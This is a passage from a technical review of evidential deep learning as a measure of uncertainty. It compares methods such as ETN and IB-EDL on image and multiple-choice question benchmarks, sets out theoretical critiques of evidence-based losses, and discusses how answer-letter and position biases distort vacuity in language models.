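The image classifiers were VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The language models were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which Chun and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and RACE, keeping only the logits for A to D. They trained ETN on data that the frozen models had not been trained on, such as each dataset's validation questions.

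They then ranked the test answers by maximum probability and by concentration, to see which score better separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper calls concentration "uncertainty mass", a name that other papers use for vacuity, although a high concentration means low uncertainty. The name doesn't affect the comparison, because K is the same for every question in a dataset, so vacuity ranks the answers in exactly the opposite order to concentration.

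The table gives the results in per cent, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model.

| Method and dataset | Accuracy | AUPR: maximum probability | AUPR: concentration | AUROC: maximum probability | AUROC: concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETN, CIFAR-10 | 90.70 | 98.99 | 98.41 | 91.80 | 87.98 |
| ETN, ImageNet | 79.61 | 88.04 | 85.29 | 69.32 | 64.78 |
| ETN, OpenBookQA | 88.80 | 97.15 | 94.57 | 83.21 | 73.60 |
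| ETN, RACE | 89.69 | 97.60 | 96.00 | 84.96 | 77.69 |
| IB-EDL, CIFAR-10 | 88.69 | 97.90 | 97.75 | 87.58 | 86.19 |
| IB-EDL, OpenBookQA | 81.60 | 94.33 | 83.10 | 79.98 | 63.71 |
| IB-EDL, RACE | 86.00 | 96.20 | 92.70 | 82.85 | 77.21 |

The AUPR figures look better than they are because correct answers count as the positives. A random ranking would have an AUPR equal to the accuracy, which is 90.70 for ETN on CIFAR-10. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) counts wrong answers as the positives instead. Its evidential classifier had an accuracy of 89.9% and an AUROC of 89.7 on CIFAR-10, both close to the figures in the table, but an AUPR of only 48.8. This was still a good result, because chance level was about 10.

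Even the worst possible ranking has an AUPR above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that the minimum is

1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

where π is the share of positives. For IB-EDL on OpenBookQA, π is 0.816, so the AUPR could not have been lower than 62, and guessing would give 81.6. Concentration scored 83.1, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC of 63.7 is more clearly above chance. The likely reason for the difference is that some wrong answers had very high concentrations, since AUPR depends heavily on the top of the ranking.

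The formula also shows that two of the AUPRs published for Laplace-LoRA are impossible. On OpenBookQA, the paper reports an accuracy of 86.07% and an AUPR of 51.27, but the minimum AUPR at that accuracy is 68. The AUPR reported for RACE is also below its minimum, so neither figure is usable as a baseline.

### What concentration adds

Chun and colleagues tested four evidential methods on the two image datasets and on both question datasets with each language model. Maximum probability detected wrong answers better than concentration in all 24 comparisons, on both AUPR and AUROC, though on CIFAR-10 the difference was sometimes within the variation between training runs.

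Some advantage for maximum probability is to be expected, because it also falls when evidence conflicts, while concentration responds only to the total.

The size of the advantage differs between images and answer letters. For ETN, the AUROC gap was 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, but 7 on RACE and 10 on OpenBookQA with Llama-3.1-8B. With Gemma-2-9B, it was 10 points on RACE and 18 on OpenBookQA. For IB-EDL, the gap was 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 16 on OpenBookQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

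These gaps suggest that concentration is a weaker guide to errors on answer letters than on images, but the evidence is limited. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so ETN's results with Llama-3.1-8B depend on 56 wrong answers, and the published margins of error cover only differences between three training runs. The pattern also depends on the method. The Dirichlet Meta-Model, which predicts a Dirichlet distribution from hidden states throughout the classifier, had a gap of 7 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and, with Llama-3.1-8B, on both RACE and OpenBookQA.

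An experiment on speech helps explain why concentration does almost as well as maximum probability in some cases and much worse in others. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 30 spoken commands. They ranked the predictions by either vacuity or the entropy of the expected probabilities, and withheld the most uncertain until 99.9% of the rest were correct. They then measured what share of all the recordings the classifier still got right.

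Under this rule, an ordinary softmax classifier got 88% of all recordings right with entropy and 62% with vacuity. Adding the usual KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes changed these results to 85% and 80%. An evidential classifier trained with the penalty got 82% right with either measure. Without the penalty, it got 76% with entropy and 47% with vacuity.

The penalty probably helps vacuity by making it almost the same score as entropy. It pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero, so most of the remaining evidence is for a single class. If one class has evidence e and the others have none, its expected probability is (e + 1)/(e + K) and the vacuity is K/(e + K). As e grows, the probability rises and both entropy and vacuity fall, so the two scores rank predictions in the same order. Vacuity then works as well as the probabilities do, but adds no information about which answers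 are wrong. Hayta and colleagues also observed that the two scores sometimes accept nearly the same predictions, though they tested only one dataset and only familiar inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Concentration is supposed to show when a model lacks knowledge, so unfamiliar inputs are a fairer test of it than wrong answers. For this test, Chun and colleagues used two measures of the Dirichlet distribution that depend on concentration, rather than concentration itself. Mutual information is the entropy of the expected probabilities minus the average entropy of the sets of probabilities drawn from the distribution. Differential entropy measures how widely the distribution is spread.

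The unfamiliar images for the CIFAR-10 classifier were house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. For ImageNet, they were hard-to-classify photographs (ImageNet-A), sketches, and artistic renditions of objects. The language models received questions from MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. The paper lists the subjects as mathematics, computer science and health, but its supplement lists engineering instead of health. The table gives ETN's AUROC in per cent, again with Llama-3.1-8B.

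| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Maximum probability | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 88.60 | 88.40 | 88.79 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.40 | 84.50 | 84.84 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-A | 81.81 | 77.21 | 76.35 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 78.34 | 74.08 | 73.44 |
| ImageNet, renditions | 79.42 | 75.63 | 74.88 |
| OpenBookQA, MMLU | 87.09 | 85.30 | 86.27 |
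| RACE, MMLU | 87.57 | 81.42 | 81.81 |

The evidential measures did about as well as maximum probability on CIFAR-10, beating it by less than half a point at best. They did worse than maximum probability on ImageNet and on both sets of questions. The gap was about as large on ImageNet as on RACE, so the change from images to letters cannot fully explain it.

Maximum probability had nearly equal AUROCs with RACE and OpenBookQA as the familiar data, but its AUPR was 96.80 with RACE and 91.70 with OpenBookQA. RACE has many more test questions, so familiar questions made up a larger share of the data and the chance-level AUPR was higher.

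### Limits of the comparison

ETN's advantage over the other methods is partly due to how Chun and colleagues trained those methods. Most of them fine-tuned the classifier again on the small held-out sets, which often made it less accurate. On ImageNet, the frozen classifier was 80% accurate, but accuracy fell to 46% after further ordinary training, 33% with an evidential loss and 23% with IB-EDL. The Dirichlet Meta-Model was only 2.5% accurate, yet it had an AUROC of 92.5 for detecting its errors. Chun and colleagues dismiss that score because the model was highly uncertain about nearly everything.

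The damage was smaller on questions but still matters. IB-EDL was 82% accurate on OpenBookQA here, compared with 89% in the original experiments by Li and colleagues, who used a similar Llama model and the full training set. The poor result for IB-EDL's concentration may therefore not apply to the method as Li and colleagues used it. Chun and colleagues also kept the version of each baseline with the highest accuracy on the held-out data, a criterion that does not favour good uncertainty estimates, but kept the version of ETN with the lowest loss.

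The results also lack an important baseline, the frozen model's own softmax probabilities. Without it, we can't tell how much of ETN's success comes from the evidential output and how much from leaving a good classifier unchanged. The nearest substitute is the model after further ordinary training. With Llama-3.1-8B, that model's maximum probability detected errors with an AUROC of 87.6 on RACE and 81.9 on OpenBookQA, compared with 85.0 and 83.2 for ETN. The supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* states that ETN had the best result on at least one of the two error-detection scores in every question-answering setting. This is not true for Gemma-2-9B on OpenBookQA, where an ensemble beat ETN on maximum probability and the Dirichlet Meta-Model beat it on concentration.

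Results on RACE improved as the preset distribution for the scaling factor moved to higher values, but got worse when it moved too far. Chun and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, which they put at about 100,000 for Llama-3.1. That is roughly the size of the model's vocabulary, but the explanation does not fit their experiment, which scored only four letters, fewer than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Even 100,000 classes should make no practical difference in the formula they cite, because it divides the number of classes by something near e^10,000 if the model comes close to the training target of 10,000.

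The supplement lists two further limitations. First, the benefits of ETN are "largely empirical rather than theoretical", and a single scaling factor is often enough, which may reflect weaknesses in evidential training itself. Second, ETN needs the logits and the last hidden state, which companies may not provide for models they offer only through an online interface.

The most important limitation for the transfer from images to letters is that the number of options, K, never changed. Chun and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with a fixed number of options, and the MMLU questions also have four. The letters stood for different answers in each question, but the experiments cannot show how concentration or vacuity behaves when one question has three options and another has five.

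## Does total evidence show how much the model has learned?

When every question has the same number of options, vacuity depends only on total evidence. Vacuity then measures ignorance only if total evidence is low on questions about which the model has learned little. Several critics of evidential image classifiers have argued that training does not make total evidence reflect how much the model has learned. Their objection also applies to language models, and pretraining adds a further problem.

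### One label does not determine a distribution

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that training labels do not record how much a network knows. Each image's label, such as cat, is a random draw from the true class probabilities for that image, so a network that sees enough similar images can estimate those probabilities. An evidential network also has to output a distribution over class probabilities, which is meant to describe the network's own knowledge. No dataset contains draws from that distribution, because each image has only one set of true probabilities.

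Bengs and colleagues simplify the problem to a coin with an unknown probability of heads. A learner should be unsure of that probability after 7 heads in 10 tosses, but almost certain of it after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. A suitable loss would therefore favour a concentration that starts low and rises with the number of tosses.

The squared-error loss does not do this. If the expected probability of heads is 0.7, the average loss per toss is

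0.42 + 0.42 / (S + 1)

The loss is 0.56 at a concentration of 2, 0.46 at a concentration of 10, and approaches 0.42 as the concentration S grows. The formula does not include the number of tosses, so the loss is lowest at infinite concentration whether there were 10 tosses or 10,000. Bengs and colleagues proved that the same failure affects any convex loss averaged over the predicted distribution, including the usual squared-error and logarithmic losses, because spreading the distribution around its mean can only increase such a loss.

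Evidential methods keep the distribution from becoming infinitely concentrated by adding a penalty weighted by λ, usually the KL divergence from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin to see how λ affects the result. The table gives the entropy of the best-fitting distribution, averaged over ten runs. An entropy of zero means complete certainty about the probability of heads, and 9.97 means a flat distribution.

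| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

With the smallest weight, the learner is certain after 10 tosses. With the larger weights, its uncertainty falls as it should, but how much remains depends on a setting the experimenter chooses, so the entropy after 100 tosses can be 6.5 or 9.7.

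Multiplying both λ and the number of tosses by ten leaves the entropy almost unchanged. This suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole set of tosses. Evidential losses usually add the penalty for every training example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of examples, and more data may not reduce the uncertainty.

### How the training target fixes the concentration

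*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* derives what such a per-example penalty leads to. Shen and colleagues showed that several evidential losses, published with quite different justifications, amount to fitting the network's output to a fixed target distribution. For the logarithmic loss with a KL penalty towards a flat Dirichlet distribution, the target has the parameters

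α_i = 1 + η_i / λ

where η_i is the true probability of class i for the image. The true probabilities add up to one, so the target concentration is K + 1/λ for every familiar image.

With four classes and a λ of 1/16, an image that is certainly a cat has the target (17, 1, 1, 1), and an image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog has (9, 9, 1, 1). Both have a total concentration of 20 and a vacuity of 0.20. These targets are the same whether the training set contains a thousand images or a million. Lowering λ to 0.0001, the default in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, reduces the target vacuity to 0.0004, although the network has learned nothing more.

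Four evidential methods were trained on image datasets of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the average epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty also changed with the training setting λ, even though the ambiguity of an image does not depend on it.

Shen and colleagues also found that the earlier proofs by Bengs and colleagues mistakenly set the differential entropy of a completely concentrated distribution to zero instead of minus infinity. One of the three theorems, about penalties that are too weak, fails once this error is corrected. The new derivation supports the other two and strengthens one of them by showing that, for any positive λ, some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data.

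The derivation assumes that the network is flexible enough to reach its target and that the penalty acts on the whole Dirichlet distribution, but the original penalty by Sensoy and colleagues does not limit evidence for the correct class. With squared error, the target is still fixed but has no simple formula.

IB-EDL uses a different penalty, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but its settings have a similar effect. In the earlier OpenBookQA example, the best mean pre-evidence for the correct letter was about 40 with a penalty weight β of 0.00001. Raising β to 0.0001 would lower it to about 21 and raise the vacuity from 0.09 to 0.16. The calculation does not use the number of training questions.

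### Comparing the output with a known spread

No label gives the correct value for how much a network has left to learn, so an uncertainty estimate has to be tested against some other standard. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose one based on repeated training. An experimenter draws many training sets of the same size from the same source and trains an ordinary network on each. The spread of the networks' predictions for a given input shows how much the prediction depends on the particular examples in the training set. An evidential network trained on only one of those sets should output roughly the same spread.

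The test used an artificial problem with two classes and one input number, x. The probability of the positive class followed a known curve between 0.5 and 0.9, and training inputs came only from the range 0 to 0.5. The reference spread came from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh dataset. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers and were trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

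Without a penalty, the loss averaged over the predicted distribution gave a spread that was far too narrow, as expected from the theory. Adding a penalty widened the spread, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing the penalty weight between 0 and 0.5 did not fix the mismatch.

The researchers then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples with different random starting weights. Without a penalty, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With an alternative loss that uses only the expected probabilities, the parameters varied widely between runs. This loss cannot distinguish parameters that have the same mean, such as (2, 1) and (20, 10).

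Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget". Its weight determines the total uncertainty across the training examples, and training determines how that total is divided among them. The absolute level therefore means little, but differences in score between inputs can still be meaningful.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) examines whether a different loss could reward the right distribution over probabilities, as logarithmic loss rewards the right probabilities. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, it argues that virtually no loss can. They add that this applies to losses computed from labels. A network can still learn a sensible distribution by distillation, for example from the disagreement among several trained models.

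### Can the scores be useful anyway?

Even if all of this is true, the scores can still be used for out-of-distribution detection, which only requires unfamiliar inputs to have higher vacuity than familiar ones. Vacuities of 0.01 for familiar inputs and 0.02 for unfamiliar ones work as well as 0.1 and 0.8, because the ranking is the same. Jürgens and colleagues themselves say that this probably explains the good results of evidential learning on such tasks.

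*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to interpret users' clicks, accepts that its training objective does not lead to the right distribution but treats the result as a useful proxy. Stopping training early and adding a penalty that favours spread-out distributions keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. Pandey and colleagues describe their work on training as "orthogonal" to research on whether evidential uncertainty is reliable.

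Shen and colleagues agree that evidential methods can detect unfamiliar inputs, but explain this differently. Energy-based detectors score each input by its energy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Training makes this sum large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. If the exponentiated logits serve as the Dirichlet parameters, the sum is the concentration. On this view, an evidential classifier is an energy-based detector, and the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient notation for it.

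Two of their experiments support this interpretation. In the first, they replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters and fixed targets. The networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before, so detection did not depend on the statistical reasoning behind the original loss. In the second, they varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and smaller values consistently improved detection. With ten classes, the smallest value sets a target vacuity of about 0.001 for familiar images, regardless of how many the network has seen. The literal reading of vacuity is therefore least plausible at the setting that gave the best detection.

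The practical defence still holds where tests confirm it, but the ranking is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere, because the target applies only to inputs like the training data. Unless training includes unfamiliar examples, the concentration for other inputs depends on how the network extrapolates. In a two-dimensional test, an evidential method that used neither unfamiliar examples nor a density estimate could not separate the training region from its surroundings. The IB-EDL models were also trained without unfamiliar questions, so their vacuity on such questions also depends on extrapolation.

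### What pretraining leaves undetermined

Language models are trained with softmax, which gives the same probabilities when a constant is added to every logit. That shift does change the evidence computed with softplus. The table shows three sets of logits for the letters A to D, each differing from the next only by a constant of 3 on every logit.

| Logits | Softmax probability of A | Total evidence | Expected probability of A | Vacuity |
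|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, −3, −3) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 4.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| (5, 3, 3, 3) | 0.71 | 14.15 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

An ordinary classifier treats the three cases as identical. Interpreted as evidence, the first case looks like near-total ignorance and the third looks like a well-supported answer. But A's expected probability is lower in the third case than in the second, because the constant also adds evidence for the wrong letters.

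In the paper on the *Evidential Transformation Network* (ETN), Chun and colleagues state the general problem as a proposition: minimising cross-entropy, the usual softmax loss, does not determine the Dirichlet concentration. They assume that the classes are perfectly separable and that the model can produce any logits. Under these assumptions, the loss can approach zero whether the concentration stays finite or grows without limit.

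For example, suppose A is correct and the logits are (5, −20, −20, −20). Softmax gives A a probability of almost exactly 1. Softplus gives a concentration of 9.0 and a vacuity of 0.44. Logits of (50, 25, 25, 25) have the same differences and therefore the same loss, but they give a concentration of 129 and a vacuity of 0.03.

Pretraining constrains the overall level of the four letters' logits a little, because its softmax covers the whole vocabulary. Raising only the logits of A, B, C and D makes a letter more likely as the next token. But a list of lettered options followed by "Answer:" makes a letter likely even if the model can't predict which one is right, so a high level shared by all four letters may reflect the prompt's format more than what the model has learned about the subject. Ordinary fine-tuning with softmax over the four letters alone removes even this constraint.

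Some methods nevertheless treat a pretrained model's logits as evidence. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) builds a Dirichlet distribution from the largest logits at each token, and *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does the same with a smaller model that imitates a closed one. The second paper argues that softmax discards the absolute scale of the evidence. Softmax does discard the absolute scale of the logits, but that scale doesn't necessarily measure evidence, because the pretraining loss never trained it to.

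*Semantic Energy* (2025), which also builds an uncertainty score from logits, acknowledges a version of this problem. It attributes any useful meaning in the logits' scale to the network's initial weights and regularisation during training. These may be enough to make the scores work in practice, but they give no reason to expect the same scale in another model.

Evidential fine-tuning helps because its loss depends on the shared level of the logits, so training can adjust that level for questions like those in the training set. On other questions, part of the level may still come from pretraining. ETN can adjust the logits of each question separately. Its general form allows a vector or matrix as the multiplier, but the single factor described earlier can only scale (5, 3, 3, 3) and cannot subtract 3 from every logit.

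### An experiment that counted the evidence

If training does not give concentration a meaning, an experimenter can try to supply one. In *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, Wang (2026) tried this with a task where training support can be counted. Small language models learned to predict the next character in *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight, and Wang counted how often each eight-character context occurred in the training text.

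The training text had about one million characters, drawn from an alphabet of 48, and 511,526 different contexts. The main model output the next-character probabilities and the concentration S separately, so changing S could not change the prediction. The usual formula, α_i = e_i + 1, does not allow this separation, because it requires a high concentration for a very confident prediction.

Under explicit supervision, the target for S was the context's count plus 4.8. Wang added a count loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, equal to the squared difference between the logarithms of S and its target, with a weight of 0.3. Wang withheld the count loss from 20% of the contexts, though the model still learned to predict the characters that followed them. The model therefore could not succeed on these contexts simply by fitting their count labels.

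The main test used contexts that occurred at least twice and had the same next character at least 90% of the time. This left 54,122 contexts with count labels in training and 13,616 without. Frequent contexts may also have more confident predictions, so Wang used a partial rank correlation, which measures how well S ranks contexts by count after removing what entropy and maximum probability explain. A value of 0 means S adds no information about count beyond those two measures, and 1 would be a perfect ranking.

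A further test paired held-out contexts that had the same predicted character and almost the same confidence. In each pair, one context had occurred at most twice in training and the other at least 20 times. The last test took contexts from unseen chapters and measured how well vacuity separated those that had never occurred in training from those that had. The table gives averages over five training runs.

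| Training method | Accuracy | Partial correlation, held-out counts | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC, unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, separate S | 48.7% | 0.001 | 52% | 0.507 |
| Cross-entropy with count supervision | 48.3% | 0.201 | 82% | 0.772 |
| Evidential loss, separate S | 44.5% | 0.001 | 53% | 0.508 |
| Evidential loss with count supervision | 44.1% | 0.022 | 58% | 0.562 |
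| Evidential loss, α_i = e_i + 1 | 48.9% | −0.036 | 55% | 0.522 |

After evidential training without count labels, total evidence S gave essentially no information about training support beyond what confidence already provided. The usual parameterisation did no better. Training with count labels and cross-entropy raised the correlation to 0.201. This is still weak, but it was the same on contexts with and without count labels, so the model had learned something that generalised beyond the labelled contexts.

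The AUROC of 0.772 for unseen contexts was also well above the 0.490 for an ordinary model's entropy. A search for similar contexts among 50,000 stored internal representations did about equally well, at 0.769. Looking up the context in the training text would give a perfect score, but the learned output has the advantage of needing neither the text nor the stored representations.

Adding the same count loss to the evidential loss helped much less. In one run with a weight of 10 instead of 0.3, the correlation reached 0.133, but accuracy fell to 33.6%. The two objectives apparently conflicted in this small model.

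Even the successful version estimated the actual count poorly. Its typical error on held-out contexts was 0.575, compared with 0.304 for always guessing the average logarithm of the target. The constant guess was usually close because most contexts were rare. When Wang gave rare and frequent contexts equal weight, the model had the lower error, 1.030 against 1.673 for the constant guess.

More importantly for a user, knowing the count did not help find mistakes. Wang ranked predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate as more were accepted. The result was 0.283 with entropy and 0.515 with vacuity, where lower is better. A random order would give about 0.517, the model's overall error rate. When Wang tried combining the two scores, entropy alone did best on the validation data. About 56% of the errors occurred in contexts the model had seen in training, where several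 different characters could follow.

The experiment was very small. It used one novel, individual characters instead of words, and a network with two layers and 64 numbers per position. Repeated strings are also a crude measure of knowledge, and they have no obvious equivalent in multiple-choice questions, since a model can know the answer to a question whose exact wording it has never seen. The experiment still tests the central claim directly, under conditions that should have favoured the evidential reading, including an exact count and a separate output for concentration.

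### Evidence that comes from the prompt

A language model's logits also depend on its input text. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. With no added text, the highest logit was 30.62, for "Joe", the start of an answer that had been correct but was out of date. When they added a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the highest was 45.28, for the beginning of "Oliver". If logits are treated as evidence, the model had more evidence for an invented president than for a real one.

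The main experiment used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions with supporting passages. A language model rewrote the passages to contain plausible errors. Three models with seven to twelve billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. The researchers computed epistemic uncertainty from the largest logits for each token, using the method from *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*.

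They then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with the misleading one. If uncertainty reflected a conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge, it should have risen. Instead, its distribution became narrower and shifted towards lower values, most strongly for Gemma3-12B and only modestly for Fanar1-9B. These distributions cover the most certain tokens in each response, so they may miss uncertainty elsewhere in it.

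Lower uncertainty can be reasonable if the model treats the passage as true, and correct passages lowered it too. But the score then combines support from the prompt and from training. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune the models with an evidential loss, and the models answered in free text, so the size of the effect may differ for answer letters. The same ambiguity arises in datasets such as RACE, where every question comes with a passage. Low vacuity may mean that the model learned the subject, or only that the passage strongly supports one option.

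## Does a letter mean the same thing from one question to the next?

An image classifier can learn the class "cat" from features that recur in photographs of cats, such as whiskers and pointed ears, but answer letters have no such features. In the earlier question about electrical conduction, B means copper only because "copper" follows "B)" in the prompt, and in the next question B may mean photosynthesis. McNamara describes the letters as placeholders whose content changes with each question.

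A letter stands for a different answer in each question, which weakens the analogy between evidence and counts of observations. Each photograph of a cat is one more observation of the same class, but earlier questions with the answer B don't help a model answer a question about copper. A model that learns from them that B is often right has learned a bias toward that letter.

### From the best option to its letter

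To answer with a letter, a language model has to select the best option and then output its label. Researchers use the term "symbol binding" for matching an option to its label. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this step with questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested could write the right colour every time, but some made mistakes when they had to give its label from a list of four. Low evidence for the correct letter can therefore come from poor binding, even when the model can produce the right answer.

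Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the answer letter is determined. They ran a model on two versions of a question, one with the correct answer at A and one with it at B. Then they copied the hidden state at the last position of one layer from the second run into the first, and checked whether the answer changed from A to B. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the decisive layer was the 24th. Copying states from earlier layers did not change the answer, and later layers mostly strengthened the existing choice.

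When the prompt labelled the answer options Q, Z, R and X, the hidden states of Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes favoured A, B, C and D at first and switched to the prompt's labels only in the late layers.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a hidden state, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as these models answered the easier ARC questions. Then they shuffled the labels but left the options in place, so that a list might run C, A, D, B. Just after the last option, the probes could identify the chosen option's position but not its letter, while just before the answer the reverse was true.

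Patching gave similar results. Changing the hidden states along the probes' directions had almost no effect just after the last option but a strong effect at the final token before the letter. This is good evidence that the letter's logit depends on a late binding step, at least in two fairly small models. Evidential methods take their evidence from after that step, so it reflects both how well an option fits the question and how well the model has matched the option to its letter.

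### A condition that evidence should meet

Changing the order of the options does not change the question. If evidence belongs to the options, it should move with them. When copper moves from B to D, the evidence that was at B should appear at D. Writing e(o, π) for the evidence that option o receives under ordering π, the condition is

e(o, π) = e(o, π′)

for every option and every pair of orderings. S then stays the same, because it is the sum of the same numbers in a different order. Vacuity stays the same too.

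Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings. To check the condition, an experimenter runs the model on all 24, matches each letter to the option it stood for, and compares each option's evidence and the total evidence across orderings.

Suppose the options in the conduction question are iron, copper, rubber and glass, with logits of 0.5, 3, −1 and −2 that depend only on the options. Every ordering then gives an S of 8.46 and a vacuity of 0.47. Now suppose the model also has a letter preference, which adds 1 to the logit of the option at A and subtracts 1 from the logit of the option at D. The table shows four of the 24 orderings.

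| Options from A to D | Evidence from A to D | S | Vacuity | Expected probability of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iron, copper, rubber, glass | 1.70, 3.05, 0.31, 0.05 | 9.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| copper, iron, rubber, glass | 4.02, 0.97, 0.31, 0.05 | 9.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| glass, iron, copper, rubber | 0.31, 0.97, 3.05, 0.13 | 8.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| glass, iron, rubber, copper | 0.31, 0.97, 0.31, 2.13 | 7.73 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

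Across all 24 orderings, vacuity ranges from 0.43 to 0.52, although reordering the options doesn't change what the model has learned about conduction. The model picks copper every time, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. In the third row, S is the same as it would be without the letter preference, but only because rubber and glass have swapped evidence values. The check therefore has to cover the evidence for each option as well as the total.

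*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) distinguishes models whose whole prediction stays the same when the options are reordered from models that only keep the same chosen answer. It focuses on keeping the chosen answer the same because that is the more practical goal. The chosen answer does stay the same in the copper example, but using vacuity requires the whole prediction to stay the same.

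A check that takes less computation uses only four orderings, rotating the list by one place each time so that every option appears once at every letter. In the example, rotating the order in the first row gives values of S from 7.92 to 9.11, compared with 7.73 to 9.35 for all 24 orderings. Using even fewer orderings risks missing unstable questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), an audit of a decision model that does not generate text token by token, two random orderings exposed only 56% of the unstable five-option questions, while four orderings exposed 92%.

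No published study appears to have run this check on an evidential language model. McNamara varied the number of options but not their order. The available evidence comes from ordinary models, where researchers usually record whether the chosen option changes. If it does, the condition would fail if the same logits were used as evidence, because softplus never changes which logit is highest. The condition can still fail when the choice stays the same.

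### Preferences for letters and positions

The best-known early study is *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 models. In one experiment on MMLU, the correct answer had the same letter in every question. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models in per cent.

| Model | Original order | Always at A | Always at B | Always at C | Always at D |
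|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

On a sample where each letter was correct equally often, Llama-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, 32% of the time.

A model may favour A because of the letter itself or because A comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B could label any position, and in another test removed them. They measured bias by how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. This suggests the letters were the main cause in that model, though several others still strongly preferred certain positions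 without any letters.

Later results differ. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with the question text hidden, and found that an option's position mattered more than its letter. The distinction matters little for vacuity, since a preference for either a position or a letter changes a logit for reasons unrelated to the option's content.

Zheng and colleagues describe the observed probability of a letter as proportional to a preference for the letter multiplied by the model's belief in the option. In logits, this adds a fixed amount for each letter, as in the copper example. After softmax, an experimenter could remove its effect by division. After softplus, its effect on the evidence depends on which option is at the letter. Moving copper to A adds 0.97 to S, while moving glass there adds 0.19.

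*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, tested 41 versions of openly available models on 12 benchmarks. On benchmarks with at least three options, moving the correct answer from a model's worst letter to its best changed accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

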